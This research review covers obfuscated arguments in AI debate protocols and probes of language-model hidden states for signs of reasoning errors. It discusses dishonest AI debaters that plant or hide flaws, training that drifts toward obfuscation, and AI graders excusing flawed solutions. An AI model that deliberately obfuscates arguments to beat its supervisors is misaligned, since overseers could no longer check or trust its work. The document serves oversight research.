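If the builder's guesses about A, B and C are independent, each row has a 25% chance. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims at the bottom of the tree, each with slightly less than a 0.1% chance of being false. The builder has used 1,023 statements to produce them, but anyone who could determine whether the right ten were true, starting with A, would find the flaw.

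The builder's doubt is 50% for each of the first two claims, 25% for each of the next four, and so on down the tree. The doubts at every level add up to 100%. The result of a readout therefore depends on where researchers take it, because the builder is unsure of its claims at the top and nearly sure of each one at the bottom. A builder that knew its claims were true would have almost no doubt at either level, so the top is the better place to look for signs of the recipe.

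There is a little evidence that doubts spread out like this in practice, but it comes from a single argument tree with probabilities that a person wrote down. Barnes and Christiano studied a physics question about a ball on a string. A reader noticed that, going by these probabilities, the honest debater doubted each part of the dishonest argument equally, as if the debater knew only that the conclusion was false.

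The formal example makes the recipe look easier than it is. No honest debater would say "if (if B, then A), then A", and a judge would ask what B had to do with the question. A physics argument needs subclaims that matter to the answer but that the builder can't judge, and these are hard to find because knowing about one piece of physics usually helps with the next. Barnes has become less sure that the recipe works for every claim, and in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) called it plausible that the recipe fails under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured. Where it fails, the builder will doubt some steps more than others, and a readout of the steps could detect the difference.

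### Three builders of one argument

Three different models could write the same 1,000-step argument, word for word, with the same mistake at step 612.

One model planted the mistake in step 612 and is certain that the step is wrong. Because that mistake fully explains why the conclusion is false, the probability the model assigns to an error in each other step stays at 0.1%.

Another model followed the recipe and chose subclaims because they were hard to judge. It represents the conclusion as false but doesn't distinguish the flawed step, step 612, from the others. Its hidden states may still contain information about how it chose the subclaims, and that information could be present wherever it applied the recipe, at right and wrong steps alike. A probe that detected this information could show that the argument was deliberately obfuscated without helping anyone find the flaw.

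The last model learned to write arguments by being rewarded whenever it persuaded a judge. It may have no belief about any step, because nothing in its training required one. It can still end up producing obfuscated arguments. If opponents expose the flaws they can locate, only sound arguments and those whose flaws nobody can locate keep earning reward. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that training may drift towards obfuscation in some settings, since it appeared unplanned in the experiments with human debaters. Brown-Cohen and Irving give an innocent example, a programmer who puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, and the programmer probably doesn't know where they are.

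The table shows what each model's beliefs imply for a readout taken while it writes. The last column assumes a checker has confirmed 990 steps and told the model so, leaving step 612 and nine others unconfirmed. None of the entries is an experimental result.

| Builder | Global signal | Location signal | Doubt after 990 steps are confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted the mistake | Yes | Yes, at step 612 | Still almost all on step 612 |
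| Followed the recipe | Yes | No | About 10% on each of the ten |
| Trained to persuade | Perhaps none | No | Perhaps no change |

Some entries are uncertain because a model that can work something out may not compute it while doing something else. For example, a model trained to persuade may answer correctly when asked directly whether the conclusion is true. The same weights produce that answer and the argument, but the model doesn't necessarily run the computation behind the answer while it is arguing.

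Failing to find a location signal does not distinguish the recipe-follower from the persuader, though a global signal might. Showing that a model's argument differs from the reasoning behind its own view would not be enough either. Barnes and Christiano considered this difference as a possible mark of obfuscated arguments and found that honest arguments often share it, because an expert's own shortcuts may not convince a layperson.

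### Making the prover locate the flaw

In prover-estimator debate, the estimator puts a probability on each subclaim and the prover disputes one of them. The protocol is designed around the recipe-follower's beliefs.

Suppose a claim depends on ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator knows which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks one and calls the estimate too low. If a human judge then decided whether that subclaim was true, the prover would gain 0.1 if it was true and lose 0.9 if it was false. The subclaim is true nine times in ten, so the prover gains nothing on average. If the prover calls the estimate too high instead, the gains and losses are reversed and the average is still zero. A prover that knew which subclaim was false could call that estimate too high and gain 0.9 every time.

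The estimates also have to be consistent with each other. The main claim is false and the estimator gives it a probability of zero, but ten independent subclaims at 90% would imply a probability of 35%. The prover could exploit this mismatch, because each round of the debate includes a check for consistency with the round before. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore let the estimator make each estimate conditional on the earlier subclaims. It can give 9/10 for the first subclaim, 8/9 for the second if the first is true, 7/8 for the third if the first two are true, and finally 0 for the tenth if all the others are true. The product of these probabilities is zero, but each subclaim on its own still has a 90% chance of being true. The rewards grow from round to round, so a prover who catches an error by the estimator late in the debate more than recovers any earlier losses.

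This defence depends on the prover not knowing where the flaw is. A commenter asked what happens when the prover knows and the estimator does not. Irving replied that the two are meant to be the same or similar models, and that if the estimator can also see the prover's thoughts or context, the prover should not be able to hide anything from it. Irving expects this to fail when the prover is a much stronger or very different model. A planted flaw is therefore the dangerous case, but it is also the case where the prover's internals should contain a signal of the flaw's location. Letting the estimator see the prover's thoughts is in effect a way to read that signal.

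In harder cases the estimator cannot just divide its doubt by the number of subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that there are always estimates that the prover cannot distinguish from the truth, averaged over many questions. The proof starts from uniform guesses and adjusts them to remove any pattern in the errors that the prover could exploit. Nobody can do this in practice, because each adjustment requires the true answers. But a limited number of adjustments is enough, so an estimator not much larger than the prover must exist. Its size grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, so a debate has to split a long argument a few pieces at a time.

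### Stability and the 2026 correction

The main theorem shows that *soundness* holds for any argument, meaning here that a dishonest prover cannot expect to gain much. *Completeness*, meaning that an honest prover can count on some reward, holds only if the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and the argument is stable. In a stable argument, small errors about the subclaims cannot add up to a large error about the conclusion.

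Stability matters because a dishonest estimator can use the same defence as an honest one. Suppose the main claim and all ten subclaims are true. The estimator can still give the main claim a probability of zero and each subclaim a probability of 90%, using the same conditional estimates as before. The prover knows that every subclaim is true, but can gain only 0.1 by saying so. With a thousand subclaims, the gain would be 0.001.

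The definition of stability in the 2025 version of the paper left out part of this problem because it covered only estimators whose conditional estimates were all nearly right, whatever the answers to the earlier subclaims. The version corrected in July 2026 limits only the error in each subclaim's overall probability, so an estimator's errors can cluster.

Suppose 66 of 99 studies support a claim, and each of the 66 has a 10% chance of being wrong. The majority flips if 17 of them are wrong, which happens about once in 5,000 cases if the errors are independent. But the estimator could instead believe that there is a 39% chance that a random batch of 17 is wrong, and that otherwise all 66 are right. Each study still has a 10% chance of being wrong, but the verdict now has a 39% chance of being wrong, which is 3.9 times as high. For larger votes with the same two-thirds split, this ratio approaches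 4, the value of ρ in the corrected theorem. The 2025 theorem had assumed that errors would shrink by at least half at each level.

Splitting a fragile argument into smaller pieces doesn't make it stable. If a debate halves a 1,024-step argument ten times, ρ is only 2 at each level, but over all ten levels the corrected theorem guarantees the honest prover a reward of just 1/2^11, or 1/2,048.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) proposed a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. One debater splits a claim into subclaims, and the other can win at once by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise the second debater picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend only on the argument's structure, so they don't need to know which subclaim is false. If the first debater falsely claims that two thirds of published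 papers support a conclusion, at least a quarter of the papers they count as support must be miscounted, so a random pick exposes the lie at least a quarter of the time. If they claim support from 50 papers out of 99, a single error would overturn the result, and the protocol rejects the argument.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can learn about human judgements only by asking for them. For a thousand-step argument in which every step must hold, a checker has to examine at least 800 steps to be right 90% of the time, both when there is a flaw and when there isn't. The proof lets the checker question the builder freely, but assumes that the builder follows the same strategy whether or not there is a flaw and wherever it lies. If the builder's hidden states contained a signal of the flaw's location, that assumption would be false, and a checker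 with a probe could reach the same accuracy by examining far fewer steps.

### What the protocol leaves unsolved

Barnes praised the 2025 theorem as a technical achievement but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In the comments under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Jacob Pfau asked why not, suggesting that obfuscated arguments should threaten only completeness. Barnes replied that the threat to completeness had always been the point, since anyone can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty is accepting honest arguments that look the same, and Barnes did not think the protocol could do this for the original examples.

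Irving agreed with Barnes's first comment, and the post leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments. It defends the protocol on safety grounds, because when an argument is unstable, an honest prover may go unrewarded but a dishonest one still gains almost nothing. This improves on the earlier rules, under which dishonest debaters won, but it doesn't help a supervisor who needs to know whether a long, fragile argument is correct.

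Barnes also said that the definition of stability excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. That was true of the 2025 definition. The corrected definition allows such arguments, but the guaranteed reward for long ones is so small that the objection still holds in practice.

An honest prover can make an argument more stable by offering several independent pieces of evidence for each step and going with the majority. In the thousand-step example, if each step had three pieces that were each 99.9% reliable, the majority would be wrong about three times in a million. The chance that all 1,000 steps hold would rise from 37% to 99.7%. Barnes thought the honest debaters in the physics experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. But the gain disappears if the three pieces share a source of error, and Brown-Cohen and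 colleagues note that the protocol has no way to check whether they do.

Barnes hoped instead for a protocol that could recognise arguments in which the debaters would easily find any flaw. The proof that a primality test works is such an argument, unlike an argument that a large number has no factors in some interval, because a mathematician can quickly tell whether a lemma proposed for the proof is right.

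Readouts of a model's internals might help make this distinction. Researchers could insert errors into copies of an argument and check whether a location signal appears at the altered steps. Suppose the signal appears in 95% of the flawed copies and never in a sound argument. If the original had a 63% chance of containing a flaw and the readout shows no signal, that chance falls to about 8%. This figure holds only if the inserted errors are as hard to notice as the builder's own, and errors that people insert on purpose may well be easier to notice.

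## Do language models carry an internal sense that their reasoning is wrong?

Language models carry internal signals that their reasoning has gone wrong or is likely to, but much of what researchers have measured reflects how hard the question is. The models in these experiments were trying to answer correctly, and their errors were ordinary mistakes rather than flaws they had planted or knowingly left in, so the results are only indirect evidence about obfuscated arguments.

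Researchers first looked for such signals in single statements and short answers. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues showed that language models can estimate how likely their own answers are to be correct. A year later Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on hidden states to detect false statements, and Burns and colleagues found, without using any labels, a direction that separates true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on negated versions of the same statements. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a 70-billion-parameter model. The probes transferred well between five kinds of truth, from definitions to ethics, but did little better than chance (an AUROC of about 0.55) on answers that the model had changed to agree with a user. In *Testing the Limits of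 Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found such probes reliable mainly for recalled facts. The probes failed when judging a statement required computing and storing intermediate results, as judging a long argument does.

### A probe for wrong answers

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct study of this question. The researchers had a model solve 100 mathematics problems in numbered steps and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was wrong. They trained a linear probe to predict that label from the hidden state at the solution's last token. On 200 new problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.67 for the model's own confidence ratings and 0.82 for checking whether five sampled solutions agreed. Because each solution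 had only one label, the probe could learn to detect that a solution was wrong but not where the error was.

Part of the signal was present by the end of the first step. Using only the hidden state at that point, the probe scored 0.79, while a classifier using the words of that step scored 0.59. The model's stated confidence was a weak indicator of correctness, averaging 4.55 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for correct ones on a scale from 1 to 5.

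In one example, the problem was to find how much milk 52 cows produce in a week if each gives 5 litres a day. The model correctly calculated a daily total of 260 litres, but then multiplied it by 30 instead of 7. It rated its confidence 5 out of 5. The probe, applied to the finished solution, estimated a 93% chance that the solution was wrong.

Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, tested stated confidence more closely. Four models with 7 to 15 billion parameters rated their confidence after every step, and Claude Opus 5.5 identified the first wrong step in 2,017 flawed solutions. At that step, each model's average confidence that everything so far was correct was still between 95.1% and 99.9%. Among steps at the same position in a solution, stated confidence separated sound from unsound reasoning with an AUROC of only 0.500 to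 0.561. A model's stated confidence during reasoning therefore reveals almost nothing about where it goes wrong, at least for models of this size.

The probe results are less reliable than the figure of 0.95 suggests. They vary widely between models, as the table shows. Yuan and colleagues chose the best layer using the 100 training problems, so the scores in the first results column may be too high. For the smallest model, the score fell from 0.92 to 0.72 on new problems.

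| Model | AUROC, training problems (cross-validated) | AUROC, new problems | Same-problem difference (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.92 | 0.72 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.76 | not reported | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.98 | not reported | not reported |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.88 | 0.85 | −0.30 |

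Even for the 3B model, a second test on 89 solutions gave only 0.80 for the complete solution. The paper's claim that the first step captures 98% of full performance compares 0.79 with this 0.80, not with 0.95. The paper does not explain why the two figures for complete solutions, 0.80 and 0.95, differ so much.

Some labels may also be wrong because the models had to finish within 512 or 1,024 tokens. The 72B model solved only 33% of the problems, against 53% for the 3B model, and unfinished solutions may explain part of that surprising result. If so, a probe reading the last token could score well just by recognising unfinished text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) shows how much a token limit can matter. With a limit of 224 tokens, 60.6% of another model's answers to school mathematics problems counted as correct, compared with 94.2% of its readable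 answers when the limit was 448.

The last column of the table comes from a control for difficulty. Yuan and colleagues sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and kept only the problems that had both right and wrong solutions. The measure *d* is the difference between the probe's average scores for right and wrong solutions, divided by the typical spread of the scores. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a *d* of 0.55 to 0.69 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65 to 0.69, and the 14B model's *d* corresponds to about 0.54, barely better than guessing. For the DeepSeek model, trained to reason at length, the correct solutions scored slightly worse than the wrong ones, although with only 14 usable problems this could easily be chance. The paper's text gives a range for *d* of 0.55 to 0.83, which does not match the table. With the problem held fixed, three models show a modest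 signal and two show no clear signal.

### Forecasting a failure and detecting an error

A probe may predict a wrong answer because the question is hard for the model, because the attempt has begun in a way that makes failure likely, or because the text already contains an error. Only in the last case could the probe be detecting an error rather than forecasting one.

In the cow example, the first step was correct. A probe that predicted failure at that point might have been right about the outcome, but it could not have located a flaw, because the model had not yet made one and could still have continued correctly. If a program samples several continuations from that step, some may reach the right answer and others may go wrong at different places. They all start from the same hidden state, so that state cannot show which continuation will contain an error or at which step. If the model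 always picks its most likely next token, the continuation is fixed in advance, but the obvious way to find out where it goes wrong is to run the model. A planted flaw could be different if the builder chose the step in advance, but nothing suggests that the models in these experiments planned their mistakes.

A detector can achieve a high AUROC from problem difficulty alone. Suppose a model tries an easy problem ten times and succeeds nine times, then tries a hard problem ten times and succeeds once. A detector based only on which problem is being attempted gives all attempts at the hard problem the same high risk score and all attempts at the easy problem the same low one, so it can't distinguish wrong from correct attempts at the same problem. Of the 100 ways to pair a wrong attempt with a correct one, it still ranks 81 correctly and one incorrectly, and ties on the other 18, for an AUROC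 of 0.90.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, puts this in a formula:

AUROC overall = λ × AUROC within problems + (1 − λ) × AUROC between problems

Here λ is the share of pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem (0.18 in the example). Yuan and colleagues used one solution per problem in their main test, so λ was zero and every comparison was between different problems. Their figure of 0.95 alone therefore cannot show how much the probe detected beyond difficulty. Bulut also points out that they applied their same-problem control only to complete solutions, so the first-step result has no such control.

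The text classifier saw only the words of the first step, while the hidden state came from a model that had also read the question. The gap between 0.59 and 0.79 could therefore come partly from information about the question, and doesn't necessarily mean that the model was concealing an error.

To test how well problem difficulty alone predicts correctness, Bulut took 192,315 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and predicted whether each was correct from the success rate of the model's other attempts at the same problem. The predictor used no information from the solution itself, and most problems had only one other attempt, yet it reached an AUROC of 0.873. Bulut then reconstructed a probe published earlier by Joey David, which reads the first four tokens of an attempt. It scored 0.849 across problems but 0.496, about chance, on repeated attempts at the same problem.

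A probe trained to compare attempts at the same problem did little better, reaching 0.556 after 32 tokens. The remaining signal was concentrated in three of the 22 problems tested. In two of these, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning first. Bulut's study does not cover complete solutions or large models, so a stronger signal may still appear later, once there is an error to detect.

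Other researchers have predicted whether a model will be correct before it writes anything. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used trivia questions to train probes that predicted whether models with 7 to 70 billion parameters would answer correctly, and the probes generalized to other collections of factual questions. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 for predicting whether a program would pass its tests, compared with 0.657 from prompt length. The program had not yet been written when the prediction was made, so there was no bug to detect.

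These forecasts measure difficulty for a particular model, which differs from difficulty for people. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, could read both from the hidden states before the model began its answer. But the forecast got worse when the model reasoned for longer. As GPT-OSS-20B moved from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting, its success rate on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the AUROC of the linear probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network used as a probe still reached 0.76 at the highest setting, so some of the information the linear probe missed was probably still there in a nonlinear form. A forecast made at the start of a long argument is likely to be a poor guide to what the model eventually writes.

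Kirin's experiments provide the clearest case of a probe predicting whether a model will answer correctly from more than the question's difficulty. They tested Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for every token, on synthetic logic questions. The probe read the first 48 tokens of each attempt, before the model had stated an answer. On a first set of questions, it predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's token probabilities. On a second set, token probabilities combined with simple facts about the question, such as the length of the proof it needed, predicted correctness as well as the probe did. But when the probe compared a correct and an incorrect attempt at the same question, it ranked the correct one higher in 74% of 73 pairs.

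This result does not show that the model knew of an error, or even that the probe used information missing from the text. A classifier given only the text of the same 48 tokens did about as well on these pairs. The probe's advantage came mostly from pairs where the wrong attempt would reach its answer sooner than the correct one. It may have detected haste, a property of the whole attempt, rather than an error at a particular step.

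In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk tested separately whether a linear probe could detect an error and whether it could predict that the model would go on to answer wrongly. They took chains of arithmetic questions in which each answer feeds into the next, and replaced an earlier answer with a wrong one, for instance by adding one or multiplying by ten. The probe distinguished the corrupted chains from the clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model set-ups, but it was close to chance at predicting which corrupted chains would lead to a wrong final answer. A model can register an error that is already in the text even when the strength of that signal doesn't indicate whether the model will recover.

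The models could also have checked each of these errors with a single piece of arithmetic on numbers in the question, unlike a step of an obfuscated argument. A probe trained on final answers faces a further problem in detecting bad reasoning. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) found that hidden states often fail to mark flawed reasoning as invalid when it leads to a correct answer. A good score is also weak evidence unless simpler methods do worse. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), which studies how well probes find the failing step, therefore credits a probe with using hidden states only if it beats them by a set margin.

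### Attempts to repair answers with the signal

If a model's hidden states indicate that a solution is failing, researchers might be able to use them to improve the solution. Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of doing this.

Shifting the hidden states away from the direction that the probe associated with errors raised the 3B model's accuracy from 53% to at most 56%, and the strongest shift lowered it to 47%. The 7B model gained at most four percentage points. Sampling twelve solutions and picking the one with the lowest error score gave the 3B model 62%, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for the most common answer. At least one of the twelve was correct 88% of the time, so better selection could have scored much higher. The poor result is consistent with the probe largely measuring a problem's difficulty, which is the same for all twelve solutions and so can't help choose between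 them.

They also asked the model to revise solutions that the probe flagged, but this did not help. Even when they had it revise only solutions that were actually wrong, accuracy rose by just one point. Finally, they copied hidden states from a correct solution into a new attempt at the same problem. Blending the two sets of states equally cut the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to zero because its output became incoherent.

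Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is diagnostic and not causal, meaning that it can reveal an error but cannot be used to fix it. The blending test supports this only weakly, because an intervention that wrecks the output is poor evidence of whether the model normally uses the signal. Another result suggests the opposite, since subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47% on problems it sometimes solved. However, all the percentages reported for that model in this test would fit a set of 15 problems, in which case the gain was two extra correct answers.

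Other studies have had similar trouble. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a model with only 3 million parameters to solve number puzzles by trying operations and backtracking from dead ends. The model was small enough for them to search many layers and positions. Probes predicted the final outcome with an AUROC that rose to about 0.94 by the end of an attempt. But steering the model along directions found by three methods did not reliably improve its answers with any of them. Kirin's attempts to improve answers during generation also failed.

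Models can correct their reasoning when doubt is stated in words at the right place. Theron changed the confidence statement at the first wrong step to 10%, which raised the share of solutions that ended correctly by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with a statement of 95%. Inserting the same doubt after a correct step lowered the success rate by up to 22.8 points. So these models could sometimes repair an error once someone else had found it. But because a misplaced warning could do as much harm as a well-placed one did good, a supervisor would need to know where the error is, and a global signal cannot provide that information.

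A signal that cannot be used to repair an argument may still be good enough to flag the argument as flawed. For supervision, the more important question is whether flagging requires the model's hidden states or only its output probabilities, which are much easier to obtain.

### A verdict that does not reach the answer

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli compared these readouts on a task with exact labels in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026). They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter model, a list of premises and a proposed conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions followed. The others contained a single change in meaning, such as an added "not" or two swapped names. The model answered YES every time, so it was right half the time.

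A linear probe on a language model's hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, on problems whose logical structures were absent from the probe's training data. Some of this success came from the wording of the conclusions, since a probe without access to the premises still scored 0.82. But on conclusions that used the same words with the roles swapped, that probe's score fell to 0.59, while the probe with access to the premises scored 0.92. The model had therefore worked out some of the logic, even though its answers did not show it.

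Most of the model's internal verdict was also present in its output scores. Before a language model picks a word, it computes a score for every possible next token. The *margin* here is the score for YES minus the score for NO, and the model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero. Suppose the margin is around 6 for valid conclusions and around 4 for invalid ones. The model will answer YES to all of them, although a cut-off at 5 would separate them perfectly. The real margins overlapped more, but they still ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.89. Moving the cut-off to a value fitted on other logical structures raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect, mainly by moving the margins back towards zero.

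Villuri and colleagues use this comparison to distinguish three situations in which a model's answers carry no information about the truth:

- The model is *miscalibrated* if its margin ranks true and false cases well but sits on one side of the cut-off. Adjusting the cut-off recovers the verdict, without any access to hidden states.
- The verdict is *concealed* if a probe can read it but the margin cannot. Recovering it then requires access to the model's internals.
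- The verdict is *absent* if neither the margin nor a probe finds much.

The 0.6B model was mostly miscalibrated, with a small concealed part that accounts for the gap between 0.89 and 0.96. In the 8B version, the gap shrank to 0.008. If a builder internally represents its conclusion as false, its output probabilities might therefore reveal nearly as much as a probe, unless training has taught it to keep the verdict out of them. The models in this study were not trained to hide anything. They also judged conclusions without seeing a proof, so the result supports a global signal that something is wrong but does not test for a signal of where the flaw lies.

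Using a different task, Villuri and colleagues found a clear case in which an internal sense of error was absent. The model is told where an ant starts and how it moves, such as three units left and two units up, and must judge whether a stated final position is right. The wrong positions were the true endpoints of other paths, so none would look implausible in itself. On paths of four to six moves, the margin scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58. On paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.59 and the probe 0.70, which suggests the model had partly worked out the answer.

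Anyone could settle the question for the long paths by adding up a handful of numbers given in the text, so they were not hard in the way that factoring is. The small model had not computed the answer in a form that a linear probe could read. More computation might produce a verdict where there was none. On the logic task, letting the same model write out its reasoning first raised its accuracy to 90%, well above what the adjusted cut-off achieved. A probe that finds nothing in a builder's hidden states therefore does not show that the flaw is infeasible to locate, because the builder may not have done the necessary computation.

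Probes lost their advantage when the models wrote their own conclusions instead of judging given ones. Two other language models graded the results. For the 4-billion-parameter model under the stricter grading, ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.95, while probes on its hidden states reached 0.82. The visible features worked well because these models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions. When the team graded answers by matching keywords instead, the probes looked about as good as the visible features, because the grades depended partly on the surface of the text. Before the model began its answer, four simple measures of difficulty predicted correctness better than any probe.

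An obfuscated argument would lack these giveaways, so a probe that had learned to recognise fragments would have nothing to find.

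## Does the internal signal track the reasoning or only the conclusion?

A probe that flags a flawed argument may be responding to the faulty steps or to a conclusion that the model represents as wrong. Most experiments cannot separate these possibilities, because faulty reasoning and wrong answers usually occur together. Where researchers have separated the two, language models' judgements of the reasoning depended heavily on the conclusion. A probe might therefore flag an obfuscated argument even though the model represents no flaw in any of its steps.

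### Correct answers with broken reasoning

Sun and colleagues released the most direct test in June 2026 and have since revised it to include newer models. They took school and competition mathematics problems with sound solutions and damaged the reasoning while keeping the final answer correct. This gave 1,001 flawed solutions of four kinds:

- *Missing premise*: the question no longer contains a fact that the solution uses, so the solution seems to have made it up.
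- *Missing step*: an essential step is gone.
- *Shuffled steps*: the steps appear in random order.
- *Circular reasoning*: the solution asserts the answer in impressive language without deriving it.

In one example of circular reasoning, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The solution cites a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" to assert that there must be 20 trucks, and GPT 6 Astra gave it full marks.

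Two control sets of 861 solutions each used the same pool of problems. One contained the original sound solutions, and the other contained solutions with flawed reasoning and a wrong answer. Nine models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, and any score below 3 counted as catching a flaw. Every model solved at least 94.7% of the problems itself, accepted at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and caught at least 97.4% of those with wrong answers. But when the answer was right and the reasoning was flawed, o1 caught only 25.2%, GPT 5 caught 51.6%, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, caught 83.4%.

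Sun and colleagues also tested 195 American adults, who solved 80.8% of the problems and caught 74.5% of the flawed solutions that reached correct answers. The gap between solving and grading was much smaller for people than for most of the models, but the people saw only school-level problems, while the models also graded harder ones and did worse on them. People were close to chance at noticing missing steps.

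Some of the models' grading errors look more like leniency than a failure to detect the flaw. One shuffled solution calculated how many hours of a television show Jake watched each day, with every number correct but the days out of order. GPT-5.4 called the order "not ideal" but gave full marks. Another solution, to a problem about a cyclist, left out the subtraction 40 − 15 = 25. DeepSeek-R1 identified the gap but attributed it to the student doing the subtraction mentally. The models were instructed to penalise both faults, so these grades were wrong. *LogicGraph* (2026) describes the same pattern in AI judges of formal logic, which accepted a derivation that omitted the rule connecting its premises to its conclusion. A formal checker rejected the derivation.

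In their written reasoning, the models often solved the problem themselves, saw that the answers matched, and then overlooked or excused the flaw. This pattern, which Sun and colleagues call answer confirmation bias, may explain the errors.

### What the probe detected

A model that accepts a flawed solution might still represent the flaw internally. Sun and colleagues tested this in four open models with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. Each model read a problem and a solution, then judged whether the reasoning was correct. The researchers probed the hidden state at the solution's last token, before the model began writing its evaluation. All the solutions in this test had correct answers, so the probe could not succeed by recognising wrong answers.

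A linear probe was trained on sound solutions that the model accepted and flawed solutions that it rejected. For GPT-oss-20B, the probe correctly classified about 89% of new solutions of these two kinds. But when it was applied to flawed solutions that the model had accepted, it classified more than half of them as sound.

Sun and colleagues conclude that a correct answer corrupts the model's representation of the reasoning. But the same result could arise if the probe had learned to predict the model's verdict. In the probe's training data, the model had accepted every sound solution and rejected every flawed one, so training could not show whether the probe had learned to detect soundness or acceptance. A probe that predicted the verdict would classify a flawed solution as sound whenever the model was about to accept it.

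*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) calls this problem perfect aliasing and demonstrates it with a simple game. A model is given a secret bit, 0 or 1, and must tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. With allies, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same. A truth probe trained only on those conversations scored an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, so it ranked them almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same hidden states. The second probe had about twice as much training data, and the prompt stated the bit outright, which made the task easy. Even so, the example shows that a probe can score below chance when the model still has the information.

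The mix of flaws is another possible explanation. GPT-oss-20B caught most circular solutions but few shuffled ones. If its catch rates on the held-out solutions apply to the whole dataset, about 73% of the flawed solutions it rejected were circular or lacked a premise, while about 77% of those it accepted were shuffled or lacked a step. The probe was therefore trained mostly on some kinds of flaw and tested mostly on others. It may have failed to generalise between them, whether or not the correct answer also had an effect.

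Sun and colleagues then tried to improve the probe by training another on all three groups, including flawed solutions that the model had accepted. They report in the main text that it still performed near chance on those solutions, but their breakdown by type of flaw, shown below for two models, does not match that summary.

| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B: caught by verdict | GPT-oss-20B: caught by probe | Qwen3-235B: caught by verdict | Qwen3-235B: caught by probe |
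|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 93.7% | 97.3% | 100.0% | 98.1% |
| Missing premise | 68.2% | 66.4% | 73.2% | 78.0% |
| Shuffled steps | 22.8% | 84.0% | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| Missing step | 41.1% | 56.9% | 37.5% | 70.0% |

GPT-oss-20B accepted 77.2% of the shuffled solutions. Even if the probe caught every rejected one, it must also have caught at least 79% of the accepted ones (61.2 of the 77.2 percentage points) to reach 84.0%. That is far from chance, assuming that both figures cover the same solutions. The appendix describes the gap as internal detection that does not affect the verdict, which is hard to reconcile with the main text.

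The table leaves out how often the probe wrongly flagged sound solutions, so it doesn't show how good the probe is. A probe that flagged everything would score 100% in every row. The table also doesn't show that the model represented the shuffled reasoning as invalid, because a model can encode that sentences are out of order without encoding that as a fault. The probe was much worse at detecting missing steps, which are more like a gap in a fluent argument.

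Sun and colleagues also trained probes at ten points during the model's written evaluation. For flawed solutions that GPT-oss-20B later accepted, the probes' estimate of the chance that the reasoning was sound began near 50% and rose above 80% just before the verdict. They take this as evidence that the correct answer gradually overrides the model's assessment of the reasoning. A probe that predicts the verdict should also show this rise, because the verdict becomes easier to predict as the model approaches it.

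### Changing what the model believes about the answer

Sun and colleagues also intervened on the answer directly. They took flawed solutions that a model had accepted and made copies with the final answer increased by one. They ran the model on each copy and saved the hidden states at the answer's tokens, then substituted those states at the same place while running the model on the original solution. The text still contained the correct answer, but the model internally represented a wrong one.

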